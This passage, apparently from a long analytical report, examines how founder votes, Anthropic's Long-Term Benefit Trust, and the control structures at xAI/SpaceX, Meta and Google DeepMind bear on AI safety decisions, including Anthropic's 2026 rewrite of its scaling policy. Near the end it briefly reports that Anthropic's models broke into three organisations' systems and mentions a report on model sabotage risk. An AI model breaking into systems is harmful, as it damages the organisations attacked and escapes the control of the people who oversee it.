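| 75% | 35% | 68% | Yes, with 97% support |
| 85% | 61% | 81% | No |

In February 2026, the founders owned about 13% of Anthropic. If their votes matched their ownership, they would have needed about 83% of the other votes to reach an 85% threshold. With the Class F share, they would need only 61%. Morley and colleagues meant the override to become harder to use over time. If the Class F share counts toward the threshold, the override has become much easier for the founders to use, even if the written percentage is unchanged.

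The founders are now the people most able to end the Trust, but they are also its best protection against outside investors, who have lost power over it. If the Class F share counts, investors can't reach even a simple majority without the founders. If it doesn't, the founders can still block an 85% vote with their ordinary shares.

### The Trust's fourth seat, and the trustees themselves

The Trust's choice for one of its four board seats needs an additional approval, as Zinner notes, and thezvi calls this seat "trickier". Anthropic writes on the cover of its S-1 that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the four directors, which is consistent with an exception for this seat.

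How much this weakens the Trust depends on who gives the approval. If the founders' company or the directors it elects gave it, the Trust would fill three seats alone, the founders would fill three, and the two would choose the seventh jointly. Approval by someone independent of the founders would weaken the Trust much less.

An approver friendly to the founders could refuse candidates but not choose one. Repeated refusals could still leave the seat empty and the board split three to three. The chief executive broke such ties under the charter that loops examined in October. If that rule still applied after the listing, an empty seat would help the founders as much as a loyal director would. Long vacancies are realistic, because the seat that Kreps gave up in May was still empty when loops wrote.

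None of the three directors whom loops attributed to the Trust was a founder. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the other seats, and investors had used their preferred stock to elect Yasmin Razavi to the third. The general vote now fills that seat too, so the founders can choose its next occupant, and investors can no longer elect any director by themselves.

The trustees still choose one another and can renew their one-year terms without limit. They must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of new appointments. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but controlled companies are exempt, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it. According to The Standard, Anthropic is a controlled company because of the Trust's power over the board. The Trust is meant to check the founders, but its power has thus allowed a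 founder to sit on the committee that is told first about new trustees. The notice requirement gives the founders time to argue against a candidate, but not a veto.

### Protection from investors, or a power grab

Anthropic defends the Class F share mainly by arguing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company expects the structure to obstruct unwanted mergers, attempts to remove directors, and tender offers, in which a bidder buys shares directly from stockholders. Anthropic also warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. The Standard links the defences to a worry that AI could come under authoritarian control.

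Some protection against a takeover is reasonable for a company that says it may have to give up profit for safety, but the Trust already provided much of it. A bidder who bought every Class A share could have elected only three directors, and in Delaware the board must approve a merger before stockholders vote on it. The Class F share mainly adds protection against a bidder who buys enough votes to overrule the Trust, or who persuades the Trust's directors to sell.

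It also gives the founders powers that have little to do with takeovers. They can fill three board seats, block any charter amendment that the Trust's directors propose, and probably start much closer to the majority needed to overrule the trustees. The founders themselves make the case for these powers, and it depends largely on trust in them.

Critics see this as a power grab. Protos worries that seven people are too small a group to control the vote, and objects that public stockholders have to trust that the founders are suitable because they can't vote to change who has control. The drafts of the prospectus strengthen the criticism, because they show that Anthropic was ready to file for a listing with the Trust in control and only later gave its founders a majority of the votes, which they had not bought.

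The charge is overstated as a complaint on behalf of investors. Anthropic described the founders' share on the cover of the prospectus, so investors who disliked the terms could have stayed away, but demand was still nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. The Legal 500 column contrasts this with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders face a lawsuit in Delaware because they tried to strengthen their control seven years after its listing.

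The charge is harder to dismiss when made on behalf of the general public, whose interests the Trust is supposed to represent, because the public had no chance to accept or refuse the new terms. If the founders and their staff can now overrule the trustees, Anthropic has weakened its main internal check just as it became one of the world's most valuable companies. The founders may use this power well or never use it, but the trustees will know it exists, and that could make them less willing to oppose the founders over a difficult decision.

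thezvi has a different objection, which is that the Trust looks suited to ordinary good governance but not to AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds bear this out to some extent. In late October they were a global health leader, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist. The board also has a safety and risk committee, but its members when Anthropic filed its S-1 were Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, a former finance executive and White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two people who have worked on AI safety for years. Anthropic's trustees and directors can hire experts, but they have to recognise when they need them.

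### If the founders turned against the Trust

Suppose Anthropic's founders want to release a model that the Trust's directors consider too dangerous. The founders expect a rival to release something similar within weeks. The trustees support their directors.

The dispute would begin on the board, where the Trust's directors would win by four votes to three if all their seats were filled and they voted together. They could halt the release and, if necessary, dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The trustees couldn't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would need all four directors' votes. If one seat were empty or one director sided with the founders, the founders could win without changing the Trust's rights.

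If the founders lost a board vote, they could replace the three ordinary directors, but this would not change the result. To change it, they would have to overrule the Trust. On thezvi's reading, they could seek the votes of staff with Class E shares and formally vote to end or change the trustees' rights.

The open letter from OpenAI's staff in 2023 had no legal force, but it worked because the directors believed that nearly everyone would leave. At Anthropic, a similar alliance of founders and staff could vote, so it might not need to threaten anything. Voting would give employees a lawful alternative to walking out, which might make the dispute less destructive, but it would probably also remove the check faster and more reliably.

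The founders could still threaten to leave. They include the heads of Anthropic's science, computing and model design, and many staff would probably follow them. But the threat would carry a risk that Altman did not face, because the Class F share would eventually expire if fewer than three eligible founders remained.

The same rule might give the Trust a slow way to counter the founders. If a dismissed founder stops counting as eligible, the Trust's directors could start the expiry process by dismissing five of the seven founders. However, the remaining two could keep using the share for up to 540 days if they agreed, and Anthropic might not survive the loss of so many leaders. A board would be very unlikely to choose this over a compromise.

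The founders would probably win if most employees with large charitable pledges supported them. Without those employees, they would have no obvious recourse against a united board majority except to leave. The trustees could therefore best prepare by doing two things that OpenAI's directors did not: earning the confidence of senior staff before a crisis, and having evidence of the danger that the staff could examine.

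### If investors turned against the founders and the Trust

Suppose the founders and the trustees agree to hold a model back for a year. Revenue stalls, the share price halves, and large funds demand new management.

Even if every other Class A holder voted against the founders, they would lose an election by about 39% to 61%. Buying more shares on the market would not help unless the founders sold, and even then the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. A takeover bid could not succeed without the board's support. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that a Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that public benefit corporations need not seek the highest reasonable price when they are for sale. The directors could therefore turn down a generous offer in favour of one that better protected the mission.

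The investors would have their best chance in a vote if the founders split. If the seven could not reach a majority, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, and outside holders have about 78% of the Class A votes. Those holders could then elect the three ordinary directors, but the Trust's four directors would still outvote those three unless one of the Trust's seats were empty.

The listing made it much easier for investors to sue over the balancing duty. Before it, they needed 2% of the stock, which would cost around $30 billion at Anthropic's valuation. Now they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A fund could claim that the directors had neglected stockholders, and a small investor who cared about the mission could claim that they had neglected the mission. Either would struggle to win because directors have wide protection.

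Investors could also refuse to provide more money. They pressed OpenAI to restructure this way, but Anthropic could resist for longer. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and expected to net roughly $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale. According to Zinner, about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. But its commitments total about $900 billion, so it can't ignore investors indefinitely if a long delay cuts into its revenue.

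Suppliers could apply pressure sooner. Amazon and Google have no general votes, but Anthropic relies on their data centres. Zinner notes that contracts with suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, although there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision. Google and Amazon also have reason to keep Anthropic as a customer, since it has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. A year without a new model could still bring their interests into conflict with the Trust's.

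## xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind: AI developers under a controlling shareholder

Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, can overrule internal checks without allies, because each has a majority of the votes and no independent body has the right to choose directors. Anthropic's founders would need allies to overrule the Trust. DeepMind's founders sold their laboratory to Google, which was controlled by its own two founders, and then spent years trying and failing to get a legal check on the company.

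### xAI's fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. This form committed the company to doing society and the environment more good than harm. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance each year and required xAI to publish a report on its public impact.

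xAI had removed the public benefit from its charter by 9 May 2024, according to *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*, a page by the investment research firm Sacra. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC found the change in state records more than a year later, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. In the meantime, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with a public benefit form.

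xAI formally removed a check when it dropped its benefit status, and this was easy to do, since there is no sign that anyone independent of Musk had a right to object. The loss was probably smaller than Sacra suggests in calling the status one of the few formal legal checks on xAI's preference for speed, because such duties are hard to enforce. The yearly report may have been the more useful part, as it would have given outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct.

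xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both as deals between companies under common control, which means that Musk controlled the companies on both sides. Even if xAI had kept its benefit status, it would have offered little protection after the second deal, because SpaceX, as xAI's stockholder, would normally have been responsible for enforcing it.

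### Co-founders who left and a framework that came late

Musk started xAI with eleven other people, and at least six of the twelve founders had left by February 2026. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety. Another founder cited illness, and others gave no sign of a dispute over safety, so the departures are weak evidence about how cautious xAI is. They do show that founders have little power without votes, since xAI's other founders could only persuade Musk or leave. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share even if Dario Amodei objects.

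xAI's safety framework has a poor early record. The company published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its own deadline. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and published the finished framework only in August.

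Missing the deadline had no consequences inside xAI. Management had set the deadline, and no committee with powers of its own was there to enforce it. This is more telling than xAI's loss of benefit status, which came before the missed deadline but may not explain it, since OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, when its nonprofit was still fully in control. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model was not at the frontier.

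### Who can dismiss Musk

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He had 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). According to the prospectus, this would fall to 82.3% if the banks that managed the sale used their full option to buy extra shares, which SpaceX later announced they had. Selling about 639 million new shares reduced Musk's voting power by less than three percentage points.

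Musk could keep control of the board even with far fewer votes. The Class B holders, voting separately, can elect and remove 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objects to this arrangement in its *CII letter to SpaceX* (2026). The arrangement resembles Anthropic's Class T share, except that Musk, the chief executive, holds most of the Class B shares himself.

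A founder with a majority of the votes can normally still lose the job of chief executive, because the board can dismiss him before he can replace the directors. At SpaceX, however, only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, Wang and Binnie of Reuters reported in April. Officials who oversee public pension funds wrote to the company that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself, according to Fortune (2026). As a controlled company, SpaceX also does not need a majority of independent directors.

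Musk has argued for less control than this at Tesla, his car company. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes there before making it a leader in AI, enough to have influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned", as *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes him. Otherwise, he said, he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla. SpaceX's charter gives him a similar freedom, because it renounces any claim to certain business opportunities that come to him. If a director blocked an AI project at SpaceX, it might therefore reappear at another of his companies.

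### Stockholders' lawsuits at SpaceX

Stockholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue, but SpaceX has made this difficult. It is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws send most disputes with the company, its directors or Musk to the Texas Business Court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) explains that claims go to arbitration only if a court has issued a final ruling that the Business Court cannot hear them.

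Investors with claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against misleading investors, will almost certainly end up in arbitration, the bylaws' fallback. Only federal courts may hear these claims, so the Business Court must turn them away, and the bylaws then send them to arbitrators. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* notes that the arbitrators must avoid legal errors and that courts can review their awards as thoroughly as a Texas civil judgment. However, investors lose the right to sue as a class. If a false statement costs 100,000 people $500 each, a class action can recover $50 million, but hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to recover $500.

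An investor who wants to sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf needs at least 3% of the stock, while at Anthropic $2 million worth of stock is enough to sue over the balancing duty. Texas law also protects SpaceX's directors and officers from liability unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law, or went beyond the company's powers. An investor who thought the directors had been careless with a dangerous model would therefore usually have to prove something much worse.

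These terms also affect Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic therefore depends partly on a supplier whose board cannot dismiss its chief executive, Musk, who also runs a competing laboratory. There is no evidence that Musk has used the contract to influence Anthropic's decisions.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has roughly 60% of its votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026). The board can formally dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace the directors who do it.

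Zuckerberg can even raise cash without giving up control of Meta. In September 2026 he told Meta's board that he planned to sell his house in Palo Alto. California was about to vote on a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets, and selling high-vote shares to pay it could have ended his voting majority. In October Meta announced a new non-voting Class C stock, and in January it will distribute one Class C share for each existing share. Méndez (2026) reports in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* that Zuckerberg can immediately sell a fifth of his Class C shares, equal to a tenth of his whole stake. That sale would reduce his ownership from 13% to about 11.7%. Selling all his Class C shares would reduce it to about 6.5% without reducing his votes.

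A special committee of Meta's board handled the change, and in return Zuckerberg agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. The committee called it "critically important" that he keep leading the company while AI makes the industry more competitive. Meta also expects to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI over several years, and it can do so by issuing non-voting stock, which doesn't dilute his voting power. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) reports that Class A stockholders did not vote on the change because Zuckerberg could approve it alone.

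### Would other stockholders have voted for safety?

Stockholders submit proposals at Meta's annual meeting every year, most of them non-binding requests for the board to issue a report or change a policy. All thirteen proposals in 2023 failed, according to Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Voting Stake Renders Shareholders Powerless* (2023). One called for one vote per share and received more than half of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. Similar proposals have failed every year since 2014.

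The results for May 2026 in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) make it possible to estimate how everyone else voted. Class B shares carried about 3.42 billion votes at the meeting, or 66% of those present, and nearly all of them belong to Zuckerberg. If they all went against a proposal, the remaining votes against it came from Class A. On equal voting, for example, there were 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against. Subtracting Zuckerberg's bloc leaves about 0.22 billion Class A votes against, so

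1.31 / (1.31 + 0.22) ≈ 85% of Class A votes were in favour.

| Proposal in May 2026 | Share of all votes in favour | Estimated share of Class A votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Assess data protection risks of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms | 7% | 21% |
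| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

In 2026, the two proposals about stockholders' own power would have passed without Zuckerberg's votes, but none of the proposals about AI or safety would have come close. Assuming the Class B shares supported him, Zuckerberg received about 79% of the Class A votes for re-election. More than half of the Class A votes appear to have gone against another director, the businessman John Elkann, but he kept his seat.

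Earlier results were closer. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), written by supporters of the hate proposal, calculates that a 2025 proposal won more than 46% of independent votes. PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta*, on an investor network's website, puts support for past child safety proposals at up to 60%. The fall in support is hard to interpret because these figures come from campaigners and the wording of proposals changes from year to year. The figures still suggest that Zuckerberg's votes have sometimes decided a safety question.

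A founder's majority is only one obstacle to stockholders acting as a safety check. Ordinary investors also have little financial reason to vote for a precaution that mostly benefits other people, and many Meta investors apparently did not vote for one. A body like the Trust would address this, but Meta could not create one without Zuckerberg's consent.

### The child-safety settlement

State governments later obtained changes at Meta that stockholders had not. Twenty-nine states sued the company in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of hiding the harm. A federal trial began in Oakland in August 2026, and in its second week Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years.

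Under the deal, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across its platforms, lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., hide "likes" and improve its age checks. Schwartz reports in *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal* that a federal judge approved the deal the same evening. De Andres and Alacaci (2026) report in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* that about $12.7 billion is certain. The other $5.3 billion depends on competitors such as TikTok and YouTube making similar payments and changes.

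Meta described the new measures as building on its existing efforts to support teenagers and their parents. The payment is unlikely to strain the company much. Spread evenly over ten years, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, or about 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion, and Florida stayed out of the settlement because its attorney general considered the terms too weak, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The product changes may matter more than the payment. They came from outside the company, three years after the states sued, and Zuckerberg's votes could not block them.

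The episode is a poor guide to what would happen with a dangerous AI model. Children had used these platforms for years, so the states could gather evidence and use existing consumer protection laws. An AI catastrophe might leave no time for a three-year lawsuit. The case also doesn't show that founder control caused the harm, because YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat have faced similar accusations under different owners. And Meta never had an independent body with power over its products, so we can't compare its conduct with and without one.

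### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis has said that the acquisition agreement barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, and Google also promised to set up an ethics board.

The founders wanted something stronger, and for several years they negotiated for a separate legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Parmy Olson, who covered the talks for the Wall Street Journal, wrote in *Supremacy* (2024) that they called their planned organisation a "global interest company". Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. In 2023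 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. After the sale Google owned the laboratory outright, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still had 51.3% of the votes at its parent company in 2023, according to Observer. DeepMind also needed Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, when its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Google also had a good commercial reason to refuse, since it would have been paying for technology that somebody else controlled. DeepMind's founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have needed another backer willing to pay such sums and accept the same restrictions.

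Hassabis later told his biographer that he had at first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, without depending on anyone's goodwill. He decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he could take part in decisions when a safety issue came up.

### Alex Turner's account

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, calls the company a failed experiment in corporate governance in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer.

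The essay recounts that in 2018 DeepMind pledged not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist, signed the pledge too. Google's AI principles of that year ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

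In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never gave Turner an answer. A few weeks later Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Turner learned of it from a group chat.

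In a 2025 post, Google defended its new position on military work by arguing that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect people and support national security. It said it would continue to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis maintained in an interview that Google's principles had not changed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the deletion of two explicit prohibitions, although someone could sincerely believe that helping a democratic government serves the same values.

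Parts of Turner's account are hard to check. The contract is classified, and Turner only guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. In a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner warns that readers cannot verify the descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. Turner also acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But the removal of the prohibitions is on the public record, and it needed no vote because they were only company policy. The 2014 agreement was a contract, but its text is secret and nobody has publicly tried to enforce it.

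The dispute concerned who may use Google's models, so it is weaker evidence of whether the laboratory would hold back a model that failed a safety test. Holding back such a model might harm Google less than a quarrel with the US government would. But the ban on military use was clear, dated from the sale and had senior defenders inside the company. Google could probably set aside a vaguer promise about safety more easily.

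In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis, the founder who negotiated the terms of the sale, keeps access to Alphabet's leaders but no longer runs the laboratory day to day.

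Dean left at the same time with three other prominent researchers to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Turner had believed that Dean had enormous leverage because his departure would be a disaster for Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in the new company and provide its computing power. Dean's exit was friendly, unlike a resignation in protest, but it suggests that a rich parent company can soften the loss of even its most valued staff.

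Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Hassabis has also turned to outside oversight, calling for a US standards body for frontier AI laboratories, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on his proposals.

### The case for a founder with control

When Google listed in 2004, Page and Brin defended dual-class stock as a way to pursue projects that might take years to pay off, without having to please investors every quarter. DeepMind is a good example of what this can achieve. Google covered its losses for years, and the laboratory produced AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Investors with a shorter horizon might have closed the laboratory or pushed it towards products much earlier.

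The same argument can apply to safety. A founder whom investors cannot dismiss can delay a profitable model, and one who has led the company for years may understand its risks better than part-time directors do. This is essentially how Anthropic defends its founders' 50.1%. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, acknowledges that many SpaceX investors likewise see Musk's freedom as an advantage, but argues that even they should worry about the lack of constraints on him.

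Protection from investors works equally well for a reckless founder, and patience can be expensive. Meta has lost more than $60 billion on virtual reality and related products since 2020, and Zuckerberg could continue because nobody could overrule him. Yet Meta's share price has risen more than 1,700% since it listed in 2012, beating the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One company's success does not show whether its voting structure helped, so larger samples are more informative.

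### Three studies of founders and their votes

In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) studied the largest listed American companies, about 11% of which had a founder as chief executive. An equal investment in each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after adjusting for differences such as industry and the characteristics of the company and its chief executive. Founder-led companies also spent more on research and equipment. However, boards often replace founders who do badly, so those still in charge may be an unusually able group.

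A founder can lead a company without having enough votes to block their own removal. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) compared the market values of a comprehensive list of dual-class companies in the United States to separate the effect of insiders' ownership from that of their votes. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits and less when insiders had more of the votes, plausibly because insiders with many votes and little ownership can pursue their own preferences while other people bear most of the cost.

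Founders might also demand more votes at companies that would have had lower values anyway. To account for this, the three economists used characteristics that help predict dual-class stock but should not affect value directly, such as whether a company was named after a person. The estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

The effect of control may also change with time. *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, a 2018 speech by Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, described an analysis of 157 dual-class listings. Some companies had set a date or event that would end the founders' extra votes, and others had let them last forever. The two groups had similar values soon after listing, but seven or more years later, the companies with permanent extra votes were worth significantly less. This fits the idea that a founder's judgment is most valuable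 early on, while permanent extra votes let the founder stay in charge long afterwards. The gap may also partly reflect other differences between the two groups, because the founders chose these terms themselves.

The studies measure value to stockholders, which is a poor proxy for safety. A company could become more valuable by releasing a dangerous product before its rivals, and Fahlenbrach's finding that founders spend more on research could as easily mean faster AI development as more careful development. The results are more relevant to the claim that founders need permanent control to serve investors' long-term interests. They support keeping a capable founder in charge for some years, but not giving that founder votes that never expire or far exceed their ownership. Musk's right to elect most of SpaceX's board can last as long as a single Class B share remains, and Meta's new stock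 lets Zuckerberg sell part of his stake without giving up any votes.

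## How control of a company reaches its safety decisions

Votes and board seats affect safety only if they change what a company does with its models. The decisions that matter most are changing the safety framework, releasing a model, pausing work, and disclosing bad news. At Anthropic, two founders make most of these decisions as executives, without using their votes as stockholders. Across all the leading developers, there are two documented cases of an independent body formally asking to delay a model, both at OpenAI, and no documented case of one permanently stopping a model.

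### Who decides

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now leaves many of those decisions to management. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report and decide what to develop and release in light of it. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

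Dario Amodei is the chief executive. Sam McCandlish is the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Both are members of the founders' company that holds the Class F share.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who makes it | Who else has a role | Who could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the safety policy | The board, on a proposal from the two executives | The board consults the Trust | The board |
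| Release a model | The two executives | The board and the Trust receive the risk report after its approval | The board; also the Trust, in one special case |
| Pause or slow work | Management | The policy requires no consultation | The board, through its general authority |
| Publish a risk report and choose what to redact | The two executives | At least 200 employees see the full report | The board; the Trust can only request an outside review |

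Both the board and the Trust must approve Anthropic's risk report in one special case. This is when a major reason for going ahead is that, although the risk from AI is high, Anthropic's own model adds little to the danger rivals already create. The Trust's veto here comes from company policy, not the charter, and the board can change that policy after consulting the trustees. The requirement may also be easy to avoid, because the executives who approve the report seem to decide how much the comparison with rivals mattered. If they conclude that the model is safe enough on its own, they don't need anyone else's approval.

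*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, suggests that the board should have to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. This rule would be harder to avoid than one that depends on the role of a single argument in a long report, because a model's test scores leave less room for interpretation.

At OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that management wants. Zuckerberg can replace any director who objects at Meta, and Musk can do the same at SpaceX, so a refusal from inside either company would last only as long as they allowed it. Google's managers were able to drop their ban on AI for weapons without a stockholder vote because it was only company policy.

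### The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, and eleven other companies have adopted similar ones. Anthropic's framework set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

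Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including filters that block help with biological weapons. But it turned some of its promises about future models into recommendations for the whole industry. One of those promises was to have security strong enough to prevent a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic still says it will work towards these standards, but it no longer promises to meet them if other developers don't.

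Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting this could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

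Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The October 2024 version broadened this exception to cover any rival about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was easy to mistake it for a binding promise. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

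Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for the company to be honest about a promise than to leave in place one it would not follow in practice. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally as well. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

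The collective action argument is reasonable, but the change also made overseers' work harder. Directors and trustees who meet a few times a year can check whether a company has kept a written rule much more easily than they can judge whether an expert's argument about risk is strong enough. A director who wanted to stop a model could point to a missing safeguard under the old policy, but under the new one would often have to win a technical argument with the people who built the model.

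Once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling out the possibility was becoming harder. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one: a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one.

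This is what one would expect if management were moving a limit as its models approached it, or if the company had learned that the old limit was hard to measure and did not correspond to a serious danger. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had decided that the policy didn't require one. That counts against the first explanation, but an outsider can't rule it out.

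### What the board and the Trust did

Changes to the policy need the board's approval, and the board must consult the Trust first. In February 2026 the Trust's appointees were still a minority of the directors, so the trustees could advise on the change, but their appointees could not have blocked it on their own.

It's unclear whether a full set of Trust appointees would have voted differently. The trustees' advice is not public, and there is no sign that they objected. They may have agreed with the collective action argument, as many people who care about safety do.

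The trustees gained some influence two months later, on 29 April. The Trust can now request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. These powers are useful to the trustees because they lack technical staff of their own. However, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report when thezvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi thought the Trust should request one next time. The trustees may have seen no need, because the research nonprofit METR was already examining parts of the report at Anthropic's invitation.

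The company also chooses which dangers its policy covers. thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves hacking out of its main risks. A few weeks earlier, on 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic may be right that hacking is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but a committee that relied on the policy's list would hear less about hacking, even though it was the danger that had most recently occurred.

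### The training delay of November 2026

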